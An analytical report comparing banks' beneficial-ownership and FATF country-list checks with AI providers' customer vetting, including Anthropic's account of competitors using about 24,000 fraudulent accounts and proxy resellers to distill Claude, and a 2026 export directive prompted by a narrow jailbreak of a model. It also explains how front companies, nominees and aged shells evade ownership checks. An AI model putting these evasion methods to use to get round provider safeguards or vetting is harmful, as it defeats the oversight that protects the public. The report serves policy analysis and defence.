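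An AI provider can measure some of its errors more directly than a bank can. It can send its own model thousands of requests it knows are harmful or harmless and count the mistakes, roughly as benchmarks such as BioTIER do for biology. It could also test its vetting by paying outsiders to submit false applications, much as Findley and colleagues did with banks, along with unusual but genuine ones. This would let it estimate sensitivity and the false positive rate, though only for the tricks the testers thought of.

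The base rate would still be unknown, but it would probably be higher among applicants for a restricted model than among the public, because attackers have a reason to apply. Suppose that 10,000 organisations apply and 100 of them are fronts for attackers. A check with the error rates from the bank example would reject 90 of the fronts and 495 honest organisations, and the other ten fronts would get access to the model.

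## Can a front company pass a beneficial-ownership check?

A front company appears to do business of its own but acts for someone who stays hidden. A bank tries to find that person when it identifies a customer's beneficial owner. The check works well against someone who holds a large stake in their own name, but much less well against someone who holds a small stake, uses another person's name, or has no stake.

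### The order of the check

The note to Recommendation 10 sets out how a bank identifies a company's beneficial owners. The bank first looks for any natural person with a controlling ownership stake, often defined as 25%. If nobody holds that much, or if the bank doubts that the people it found are the real owners, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. If it still finds nobody, it identifies the senior managing official, usually the chief executive.

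Suppose the two sisters who own the tile importer borrowed most of its capital from an uncle, and the loan lets him replace them as directors. A bank that stops after finding two 50% owners will miss him. To prevent this, the EU regulation that applies from July 2027 requires banks to test ownership and control in parallel, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls a mandatory dual assessment. The regulation's definition of control, quoted in Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026), includes the possibility of exercising significant influence and imposing relevant decisions, so it would probably cover the uncle.

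At the last step, the bank identifies the firm's senior managers instead of an owner. Under the EU regulation, it must verify the identities of all the senior managers and record both that it found no beneficial owner and the difficulties that led it to this step. A large listed company may legitimately have no owner with a stake above 25%, but a firm with five employees usually has one, so a bank that reaches the last step with such a firm has good reason to be suspicious.

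### Two ways to trace a chain of companies

People often own companies through other companies, so the bank has to decide how to count indirect stakes. Suppose a person, A, owns 60% of company B, which owns 60% of company C.

One method multiplies A's 60% stake in B by B's 60% stake in C, which gives A 36% of C. This is A's share of any dividend that C pays and B passes on. The other method traces voting control. A has most of the votes in B and so decides how B votes, and B has most of the votes in C. A therefore controls C, even though 64% of the dividend would go to others.

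Under a 25% test, A is a beneficial owner of C by either method. Under a more-than-half test, A counts as one only if the bank traces control instead of multiplying ownership shares. Anthropic uses a more-than-half test to refuse customers owned by companies from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, so whether it accepts a subsidiary like C could depend on which method it uses.

Adding another company to the chain changes the result under the 25% test too. If each owner in the chain holds a share *s* of the next company, A's multiplied share after *n* levels is *s*ⁿ. At 60% per level, A has 21.6% after three levels. At 51%, A has 26.0% after two levels and 13.3% after three. In both three-level chains, a bank that only multiplied shares would miss A, even though A could still make every decision.

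The EU regulation uses both methods and adds a rule for chains that mix them. A person who controls a company that owns at least 25% of the customer is a beneficial owner, and so is a person who owns at least 25% of a company that controls the customer. In this table, each chain starts with A's own stake and ends with the stake in the customer:

| Stakes along the chain | A's share by multiplication | At least 25%? | Control at every level? | Beneficial owner under the EU regulation? |
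|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 36% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 21.6% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60%, 30% | 18% | No | No | Yes |
| 30%, 60% | 18% | No | No | Yes |
| 30%, 30% | 9% | No | No | No |

Neither method helps if the owners divide the company among enough people. When five people hold 20% each, none reaches 25% and none has a majority to trace. Any three who agree to vote together control the company, but the bank will see this only if it learns of the agreement.

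A lower threshold makes splitting ownership harder but doesn't prevent it. Five equal holders can all stay below 25%, but it takes seven to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Each extra holder is another person the real owner has to find, pay and trust. The European Commission has until July 2029 to assess whether certain types of company need a lower threshold.

### Nominees, aged companies and borrowed businesses

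Firms that form companies openly sell nominee services, in which someone holds shares or a directorship for someone else, and this is often legal. The nominee's passport is genuine, but asking about the source of their wealth may expose the arrangement, because a student who supposedly paid $2 million for a company would have to explain where the money came from.

An aged company is one formed years ago and later sold, sometimes without ever having traded. The buyer gets an old registration date. This defeats the common advice to treat new companies as riskier, because an honest penetration tester with a month-old company would look riskier than an attacker who had bought a ten-year-old one. The bank can reduce the problem by asking when the present owners took over.

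The hardest case is a real business that lets someone else use its account. Suppose a dental clinic with real patients and a real owner takes a fee to pass a stranger's money through its bank account. The clinic can answer every question about ownership truthfully, so even a perfect ownership check would clear it. To catch the scheme, the bank has to monitor the clinic's payments and notice that they don't look like a dentist's. An AI company might similarly notice that a dental clinic is sending thousands of questions about breaking into industrial control systems.

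### What Recommendation 24 requires

Recommendation 10 governs what a bank asks its customer. Recommendation 24 requires countries to make sure that the authorities can find out who owns a company. A country could once rely on a single source for this, such as the companies' own records, according to CFATF's *Revision to Recommendation 24, Part II* (2024). FATF ended that option in March 2022. FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) describes a combination of sources:

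- companies must hold adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on their own owners, and give it to the authorities in good time;
- a public authority must keep a register of owners, unless the country has an alternative that gives the authorities equally efficient access;
- the country must add any other sources it needs, such as the records of banks, regulators and stock exchanges.

The revision also bans new bearer shares, requires holders of existing ones to convert or immobilise them, and calls for more openness about nominees. Countries must assess the risk from companies formed at home and from foreign companies with sufficient links to the country.

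Several independent sources are better than one because an investigator can compare them and look into any differences. However, the register, the bank's records and the company's own files may all contain the same statement by the same director, in which case they will match even if the statement is false. FATF addresses this by defining accurate information as information that someone has verified, so the value of using several sources depends on the quality of that verification.

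### Experiments with anonymous companies

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether corporate service providers, which form companies for clients, check who those clients are. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company for tax, liability and confidentiality reasons, and nearly all of them asked which identity documents they would need.

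The researchers assigned versions of the email at random. In the ordinary version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In other versions, he cited FATF's identification rule, mentioned penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

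A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo document. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. The main results outside the separate American sample were as follows, as shares of all emails sent:

| Version of the email | Emails | Asked for no identification | Asked for certified identification | Did not reply |
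|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| FATF rule cited | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

(The remaining firms asked for weaker proof or refused.)

Only the terrorism version made firms significantly less likely to offer an anonymous company. They offered one to the apparent corrupt official about as often as to the Dane. Findley and colleagues find it particularly worrying that the corruption risk also reduced full compliance, but their counts suggest that this was mostly because fewer firms replied. Firms asked for certified documents in 34% of their replies to the ordinary customer and 33% of their replies to the corruption-risk customer. So the firms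 that replied checked both customers about equally, when under a risk-based approach they should have checked the riskier one more.

Offering providers extra money reduced their requests for certified documents, but the share that would skip identification entirely also fell, though not significantly. This is weaker evidence that providers can be bribed than the researchers suggest.

Contrary to the reputation of tax havens, firms there were stricter about documents than firms elsewhere. A customer would have needed to approach about 25 firms in a tax haven to find one that asked for no documents, compared with 12 in a developing country and eight in a rich one. In the American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents, and only ten of 1,722 firms asked for notarised ones. American firms were more careful when the email mentioned the Internal Revenue Service. Mentioning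 international law had no significant effect on firms' answers, a result also reported in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015).

About half of the firms outside the American sample never answered, and some of them may have been avoiding a dubious customer. To test this, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless note asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had little to do with risk. A bigger limitation is that the researchers did not buy any companies. Some firms that promised anonymity by email might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

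FATF's grades for countries were a poor guide to how firms there behaved. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared the behaviour of 1,639 firms with FATF's assessments of their countries. The grades for ownership rules explained less than 4% of the variation between firms, and the grades for due diligence explained almost none.

A second round followed in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many countries had tightened their laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of approaches in which a firm asked for no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, which could mean that some firms had become more cautious. The two rounds also used different pools of firms, so the figures are weak evidence that compliance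 got worse, though better evidence that the new laws had not improved it much.

For their work on banks, the same researchers set up 12 real shell companies in places including Delaware, the Seychelles, Pakistan and New Zealand. Besides the roughly 5,000 banks, they approached 7,000 intermediary firms, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). About a third of the replies that asked for more documents didn't say the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so papers from any representative would have been enough. Faced with secrecy or terrorism risks, banks tended to accept or reject the company outright instead of asking more questions. Deciding without further questions is a poor way to find a front company, because a well-prepared one gives no obvious reason for rejection.

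### Who can look up an owner

A bank that doubts a customer's answer can compare it with an official register, if one exists. In 2022 the UK register still accepted owners' declarations without proof, and Findley and colleagues found an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". (The UK began to require identity verification in November 2025.)

The United States created a register of company owners and then largely abandoned it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and from January 2024 the rules required about 32 million companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. After a series of court challenges, the Treasury stopped enforcing the law against domestic companies in March 2025. An interim rule that month limited the requirement to about 20,000 foreign companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates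 BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026).

In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what US companies and citizens had already reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change removed a burden from millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business* (2026). He has a point about the burden, since nearly all of the 32 million companies were presumably harmless. But the exemption applies to every domestic company, whoever owns it. A foreigner who registers an overseas company in Delaware must report their ownership, but anyone who wants a front can avoid this by forming a new Delaware company instead.

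American banks must still ask corporate customers about their owners when they open an account. Bisanz and colleagues note that the law requires FinCEN to revise that rule too, now that the register covers so little. For the moment, the bank's questions are often the only check on who owns a domestic company, and the bank has no government list to compare the answers with.

The EU has kept its registers but restricted who can see them. A 2018 directive opened them to the public, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that unrestricted access violated the rights to privacy and data protection. Most people now have to show a "legitimate interest", such as work against money laundering, to see them. Banks still have access, and the new regulation requires them to use the registers. If a bank concludes that an entry is wrong, it must ask the customer to correct it within 14 days.

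In 2025 Transparency International applied for access in the 14 EU countries that already had such a system. Its *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes refusals in Ireland and Hungary, a request in Germany that had gone unanswered since March, and login systems that did not work in Italy and Spain. Sweden granted access immediately. None of the registers that provided information showed when a person had become an owner, which a bank would need to know to recognise an aged company.

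New EU rules should help. Member states had until July 2026 to give general access to their ownership registers to journalists, researchers and campaigners who work on money laundering, and to make historical data available. From 10 November 2026, registers must respond to requests within 12 working days. Progress has been uneven, though. Kyckr (2026), a company that sells ownership data, reports that Czechia closed its public register in December 2025 until the new system was ready.

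### What an AI provider's business check covers

Compared with a full ownership check, OpenAI's published guidance leaves several gaps:

| Part of a full ownership check | What OpenAI's published guidance covers |
|---|---|
| Does the company exist? | Legal name and address; registration or tax number if requested; possible comparison with official records |
| May this person act for it? | Proof of authority if requested |
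| Who is this person? | Photo document and sometimes a selfie, where OpenAI requires an identity check |
| What does the company do? | Its activities or intended use of OpenAI |
| Who owns 25% or more? | Not mentioned |
| Who controls it by other means? | Not mentioned |
| Who are the senior managers, if it has no such owner? | Not mentioned |
| Are the owners under sanctions? | Possible "compliance or risk screening", with no details given |

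OpenAI may check ownership despite the gaps in the table. Its screening could use commercial databases of owners, it may request further information, and the official documents it asks for sometimes list shareholders. A provider also has reason to keep some of its checks secret, since publishing them all would help dishonest applicants prepare.

If the published items were the whole check, a front company would pass easily. It would need a real registration, a plausible business and an employee with a valid passport, and all of its answers could be true. The researchers found this weakness in banks that accepted papers from any representative.

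An AI provider would find it harder than a bank does to check who owns its corporate customers. In the EU, it could not assume it would get access to ownership registers, because the rules on legitimate interest cover money laundering and related crimes, not misuse of a model. The United States has almost no register to consult. The provider would mostly have to ask customers for shareholder records and judge whether they were genuine.

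### Anthropic's fraudulent accounts

The largest known evasion of an AI provider's access rules relied on the number of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their aim, according to Anthropic, was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and Anthropic does not sell access in China. It gave separate figures for each company:

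| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic says the companies went through commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models. One proxy ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

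These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors, made in a post that also argues for export controls the company supports. The post describes the evidence, such as internet addresses, shared payment methods and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but does not include the underlying records. None of the three companies had responded publicly or to media requests when TechInformed, a technology news site, published its account. OpenAI has similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

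By Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would hardly stand out for a software developer. Anthropic spotted the campaign only when it looked at many accounts together and saw the same kinds of prompt and payment methods, and coordinated timing. FATF applies similar reasoning to occasional transactions, counting those that appear linked as one.

It is unclear how much an ownership check would have helped. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the accounts belonged to registered companies, and it names educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups as the routes that fraudsters exploited most. It has since strengthened verification for all three. A check on a proxy's shareholders might have found only the proxy's real owner, who may not work for an AI company. FATF's definition also covers the person on whose behalf someone acts, and that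 part is more useful here because it would point to the company collecting the answers.

Ownership checks could still have made the campaign more expensive. Findley and colleagues put the price of a shell company at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. At $500 each, 24,000 companies would cost $12 million. A rule like OpenAI's, which lets each person verify only one organisation, would also require 24,000 people willing to show their passports. A laboratory could more easily afford 100 good front companies, but each would have to handle about 160,000 exchanges, and accounts that busy are much easier for a provider to notice and investigate.

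## Do country lists measure the risk of a customer?

FATF's grey and black lists rate countries, mostly on their laws and how well the authorities enforce them. A bank has to assess people and companies, so it can learn only a little about any one customer from the lists. AI providers also treat customers differently by country, and in June 2026 the US government briefly divided those customers by nationality.

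### How a country gets onto a list

The process starts with a mutual evaluation, in which assessors grade a country on each of the 40 Recommendations and on 11 outcomes. Under FATF's procedures, the country goes to a review group if any of these applies:

- it gets one of the two lowest grades on 15 or more Recommendations;
- it gets one of those grades on at least three of six core Recommendations, which include customer due diligence and suspicious transaction reports;
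- at least nine outcomes are "low" or "moderate", and two or more of them are "low";
- at least six outcomes are "low".

Another government can also nominate a country, for instance because it has seriously weakened its laws since the evaluation.

The group prioritizes FATF members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with over $10 billion of broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). It keeps the others in a pool and can take up their cases at any time.

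A priority country normally has a year to deal with the main problems. If it succeeds, it leaves the process without appearing on a list. Otherwise, FATF draws up an action plan with deadlines and asks the government for a high-level political commitment. FATF adds the country to the grey list once the government has made that commitment and FATF's members have adopted the plan.

A country that refuses to commit or makes too little progress can end up on the black list. FATF first calls for enhanced due diligence and may later call for countermeasures. It has some discretion over when to do this. Haiti has been on the grey list since June 2021 and has missed all its deadlines, but FATF has kept it there, citing continued progress in very difficult conditions.

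By the time FATF lists a country, the country's evaluation is fairly old. FATF added four countries to its lists in 2026, 17 to 20 months after their evaluation reports were adopted.

To get off the grey list, a country has to complete its plan. A team of at least five people then visits, normally for two days, and meets a minister, officials and private firms to check that the reforms are in place and that the government still supports them. Two days is enough to confirm that a new investigation unit exists but not to find out how many launderers it misses, although the visit follows years of written reports.

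Côte d'Ivoire went through these stages in about two years. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that FATF put the country on the grey list on 25 October 2024, found its plan substantially complete on 19 June 2026, and removed it from the list on 30 October after a visit.

### The lists after 30 October 2026

FATF revises its lists at meetings in February, June and October. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a page from Finland's financial supervisor, records these changes to the grey list in 2026:

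| Meeting | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None |
| June | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia |
| October | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco |

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, listed 22 jurisdictions. After the October removals, 18 remain: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen. Vietnam is closest to further action, because FATF has said it will consider next steps if it sees no tangible improvement by February 2027.

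The black list still has three countries. FATF calls for countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, and for enhanced due diligence on business with Myanmar. It has told Iran it will consider suspending countermeasures if Iran ratifies and properly implements the United Nations conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing. It has also drawn attention to fraud and scam operations based in Myanmar, and warned that it will consider countermeasures if the country has not made further progress by February 2027.

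### What a listing requires of a bank

FATF (2026) does not call for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries. It asks governments to take its findings into account in their risk analysis, and warns them not to disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or the money migrants send home. It also opposes "derisking", in which banks cut off whole classes of customers.

Suppose a Vietnamese nurse in Helsinki uses a bank account to receive her salary and pay her rent. Her nationality doesn't oblige the bank to do extra checks under FATF's rules. A company that pays a dozen recently formed suppliers in Vietnam is different, because FATF's concerns about Vietnam are relevant to the payments themselves. The bank might ask for invoices or ask who owns the suppliers. It could ask for the same information about new suppliers in a country that FATF has never listed.

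FATF demands more for countries on its black list. For Myanmar, banks should apply enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk. For North Korea, FATF tells countries to end correspondent banking with the country's banks, close their branches and subsidiaries abroad, and limit business with North Koreans. These measures leave a bank little room to decide that a particular North Korean customer is safe.

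Banks are bound by national law rather than by FATF, and national law may be stricter. The EU, for example, keeps its own list of high-risk countries, based largely on FATF's, and requires enhanced checks on business involving them. In the United States, according to National Law Review (2026), a bank does not have to apply enhanced checks to every customer with links to a country just because FATF has grey-listed it. A separate American rule requires such checks on some foreign banks' correspondent accounts, whether or not FATF has listed the country.

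The same article advises American banks to reassess customers connected to the four delisted countries without automatically lowering their risk ratings. A Bulgarian furniture maker's business, for example, did not change between 29 and 31 October. Its bank now has a more favourable assessment of Bulgaria's supervisors to work with, but no new information about the furniture maker.

### How much money stops flowing

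Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that grey-listing had a large effect on capital flows. It would have little effect on most ordinary business if banks and investors followed FATF's advice exactly. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, their working paper for the International Monetary Fund, used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 42 of which had been on the grey list at some point.

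They first looked at capital flows around the date of each listing. In the quarter of listing, inflows were more than 6% of GDP below the country's usual level, but they then recovered. Outflows had risen a few quarters earlier, perhaps because local investors expected the listing.

A country in economic trouble might lose investment anyway, so the researchers then tried to separate the effect of the listing from other causes. Their model was:

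*y* = *αd* + ***x***′***β*** + *μ* + *ε*

Here *y* is the capital flow as a share of quarterly GDP, *d* marks a listing, ***x*** contains the other possible causes, *μ* is the country's usual level and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. Kida and Paetzold wanted to estimate *α*, the effect of the listing. But ***x*** could include dozens of variables, such as American interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings, many of them closely related. To choose among them, they used lasso, a machine-learning method that penalises large coefficients and so reduces the weak ones to zero.

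Grey-listing cut capital inflows by an estimated 7.6% of GDP on average. For a country that produces $10 billion in a quarter, this would be $760 million. Separate estimates put the fall at 3.0% of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9% for portfolio investment, and 3.6% for other flows, such as bank loans and trade credit.

Some of the money might have moved into informal channels. Errors in each country's balance of payments, where hidden flows tend to show up, rose slightly, but not enough to explain most of the fall.

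Earlier studies, which Kida and Paetzold review, mostly found less:

| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle, 2009 | Bank flows in 38 tax havens | Little systematic effect |
| Farias and de Almeida, 2014 | Direct investment in 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries | Down 0.3 to 0.4% of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues, 2016 | Bank flows in 126 countries | Outflows rose, with no clear effect on inflows |
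| Collin and colleagues, 2016 | Payments over the SWIFT network | 7 to 10% fewer payments to listed countries |
| Morse, 2019 | Bank inflows in 39 countries | Down 15 to 16% |

The results are hard to compare because some are expressed as shares of GDP and others as changes in the flow itself. The SWIFT result is probably the most relevant to customers, since it is based on payments that people and companies made. Listed countries received fewer of these payments but did not consistently send fewer.

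The most recent estimate is well below the IMF paper's. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank study, estimated the immediate effect by looking for a break in inflows at the moment of listing, and found that they fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This method misses anything banks did beforehand, and they may well act early, because evaluations are public and listings are seldom a surprise. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the announcement itself has an effect than of the size of the total effect.

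Verastegui Lira also found that only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows returned after delisting, which fits with banks being slow to restore correspondent relationships they have closed. Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, welcomed his country's removal from the grey list as a way to attract investment and make international transfers easier, according to Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*. If Bulgaria follows the pattern Verastegui Lira found, it may recover only part of any inflows it lost.

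None of these studies shows that the lost money was illicit. Inflows would fall whether a launderer went elsewhere after a listing or a pension fund sold its Kenyan bonds.

### Laws and supervision are not dirty money

The main objection to using the lists this way is that they assess a country's defences, not how much dirty money passes through it or whether a given customer is handling any. The Central Bank of The Bahamas made this point about FATF's ratings in general, and Allred and colleagues found those ratings a poor guide to how carefully company-formation firms checked their clients.

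The evidence from Monaco is ambiguous. FATF wanted it to seize more suspect property and make investigators' and prosecutors' work easier. Monaco created a new offence of presumed money laundering, and its authorities report that convictions rose from three in 2021 to 28 in 2025. FATF treats a rise like this as a sign of better enforcement. It could also mean that there are many launderers in a territory of fewer than 40,000 people, and a bank in another country can't tell which from the number alone.

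The grey list also applies one label to very different countries. In February, FATF said that Kuwait had made significant progress on the vast majority of its recommended actions and listed three remaining tasks, including making ownership records more accurate. Iraq began with nine tasks, including finding unlicensed money-transfer businesses. A bank whose software records only whether a country is grey-listed will miss these differences, which are described in FATF's statements.

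Even if a list did identify the countries with the most laundering, a bank could learn little from it about an individual customer. Suppose one in 10,000 of its ordinary customers is a launderer, and a connection to a listed country makes a customer five times as likely to be one. Then only one in 2,000 customers with that connection would be a launderer.

FATF partly answered the objection in October 2024, when it changed its criteria to focus on countries that pose more risk to the international financial system. The $10 billion threshold comes from that change. FATF (2024) expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the next round of evaluations. The 2026 additions do not test that forecast, because all four evaluations behind them date from 2024.

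The announcement also promised that FATF would not prioritize a least developed country unless it agreed that the country posed a significant risk. Under FATF's procedures, however, a least developed country above the $10 billion threshold goes into the pool only if the review group reaches a consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. If the group can't agree, the country is worse off under the procedures than the announcement suggests.

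The new criteria should spare some small, poor countries whose failings hardly matter abroad. But $10 billion of deposits indicates how much damage a badly supervised banking system could do, not how much laundering it handles. FATF's best defence is that it never asked banks to judge individual customers by the list. Its written guidance supports this, but the fall in payments and investment suggests that many firms use the list as a shortcut anyway.

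### Supported regions and Anthropic's ownership rule

AI providers publish lists of the countries where they offer their services. Anthropic's list omits China, among other places, and the company bars use outside the listed countries, citing legal, regulatory and security risks. Unlike FATF's lists, a provider's list determines whether someone can become a customer.

A company can get round a rule about location by opening a subsidiary somewhere else. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to organisations that are under the control of an unsupported region because of who owns them, wherever they operate. The ban includes any entity that companies with headquarters in those regions own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. A Singapore software firm with a Chinese parent is thus in the same position as the parent. (The result for a long chain of companies can depend on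 how Anthropic counts indirect stakes.)

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It adds that these companies might use Claude to build products for hostile armed forces, or train their own models on Claude's answers and compete with American and allied firms.

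The argument about compulsion is a better reason for a country rule than banks usually have. A bank uses the country as a rough guide to what the customer may be doing, and can replace it with better evidence about the customer. If Anthropic is right, the Singapore firm's good record doesn't rule out the risk, because its parent may later receive an order that neither company can refuse.

The competition argument is weaker on safety grounds. It would justify refusing a firm that poses no security risk but sells a rival product, and it gives Anthropic a commercial interest in writing the rule broadly.

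The rule also excludes a subsidiary that makes appointment software for dentists along with one that supplies an army, even though the first could do little harm with an ordinary model. Anthropic could have offered firms like the first limited access under closer monitoring, as banks in Singapore do for customers with serious convictions. The 50% figure covers only ownership by companies. A firm owned by an individual in an unsupported region might fall under the broader wording about control, but the announcement is unclear on this.

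Enforcement is also hard, since a company that is willing to hide behind thousands of fraudulent accounts won't volunteer the name of its parent.

### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of the same model. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

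The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. Anthropic later explained that it had not had time under the order to determine its users' nationalities (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

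National Law Review (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model. The effects spread so far, the article explains, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company in Ohio might therefore have broken the rules by letting a foreign engineer use a coding tool that passed requests to Fable 5 in the background, even if the engineer had no Anthropic account.

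The same evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

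Anthropic also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking capabilities, and that probably no provider could prevent every narrow one. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, developers would have to stop releasing new frontier models almost entirely. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a statute, through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

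Anthropic had just lost its best product when it made these claims, and outsiders could not check them against the letter. The government said much less, though an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* later reported that the government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. This supports Anthropic's guess about what triggered the directive, but not its view that the problem was minor.

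The Commerce Department first eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide the model to more than 100 companies and some government agencies that the government had approved. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

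Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In one change visible to customers, Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026).

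The government never publicly explained why it responded to a jailbreak with a rule about nationality. A jailbreak works just as well for an American as for a foreigner, and its existence doesn't make a foreign nurse who uses Fable 5 to draft letters any more dangerous. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreigners. The eventual fix can't have been to keep foreigners out, because Fable 5 was available around the world again when it returned.

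Officials most likely wanted the model withdrawn quickly and used a law that regulates exports to foreigners. This is an inference, and the government may have had information it could not publish. The government also acted without such a law in the same month, when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers and OpenAI did so (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

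### How the four regimes treat a customer

| | FATF grey list | FATF black list | Anthropic's ownership rule | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Weak laws, supervision or enforcement | The same, plus a failure to commit or make progress | Control from an unsupported region, including majority ownership | Foreign nationality |
| Notice | An evaluation, then usually a year to improve | Earlier public warnings | A public announcement that mentions no transition period | None |
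| Exit | Complete the plan and pass a visit | Complete the plan | A change of ownership or control, or of Anthropic's list | Government approval |
| Individual assessment | Expected | Possible for Myanmar, very limited for North Korea | None mentioned | None at first, then approval of organisations for Mythos 5 |

FATF's procedure is by far the fairest to the listed party. A country knows the criteria, sees the criticism in advance, can answer it, and has a written list of things to do. But these rights all belong to governments. The Bulgarian furniture maker could not make its parliament act faster, and its only protection during three years on the grey list was a bank willing to look at its accounts. The individual assessment in the last row therefore matters more to customers than the other three.

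Anthropic's rule has no such protection, but it is predictable. A firm can read it, see that its parent's 60% stake is the problem, and find another supplier or another shareholder. Foreign users had no similar options under the directive, because it applied to them by nationality, which few people can change to keep access to software.

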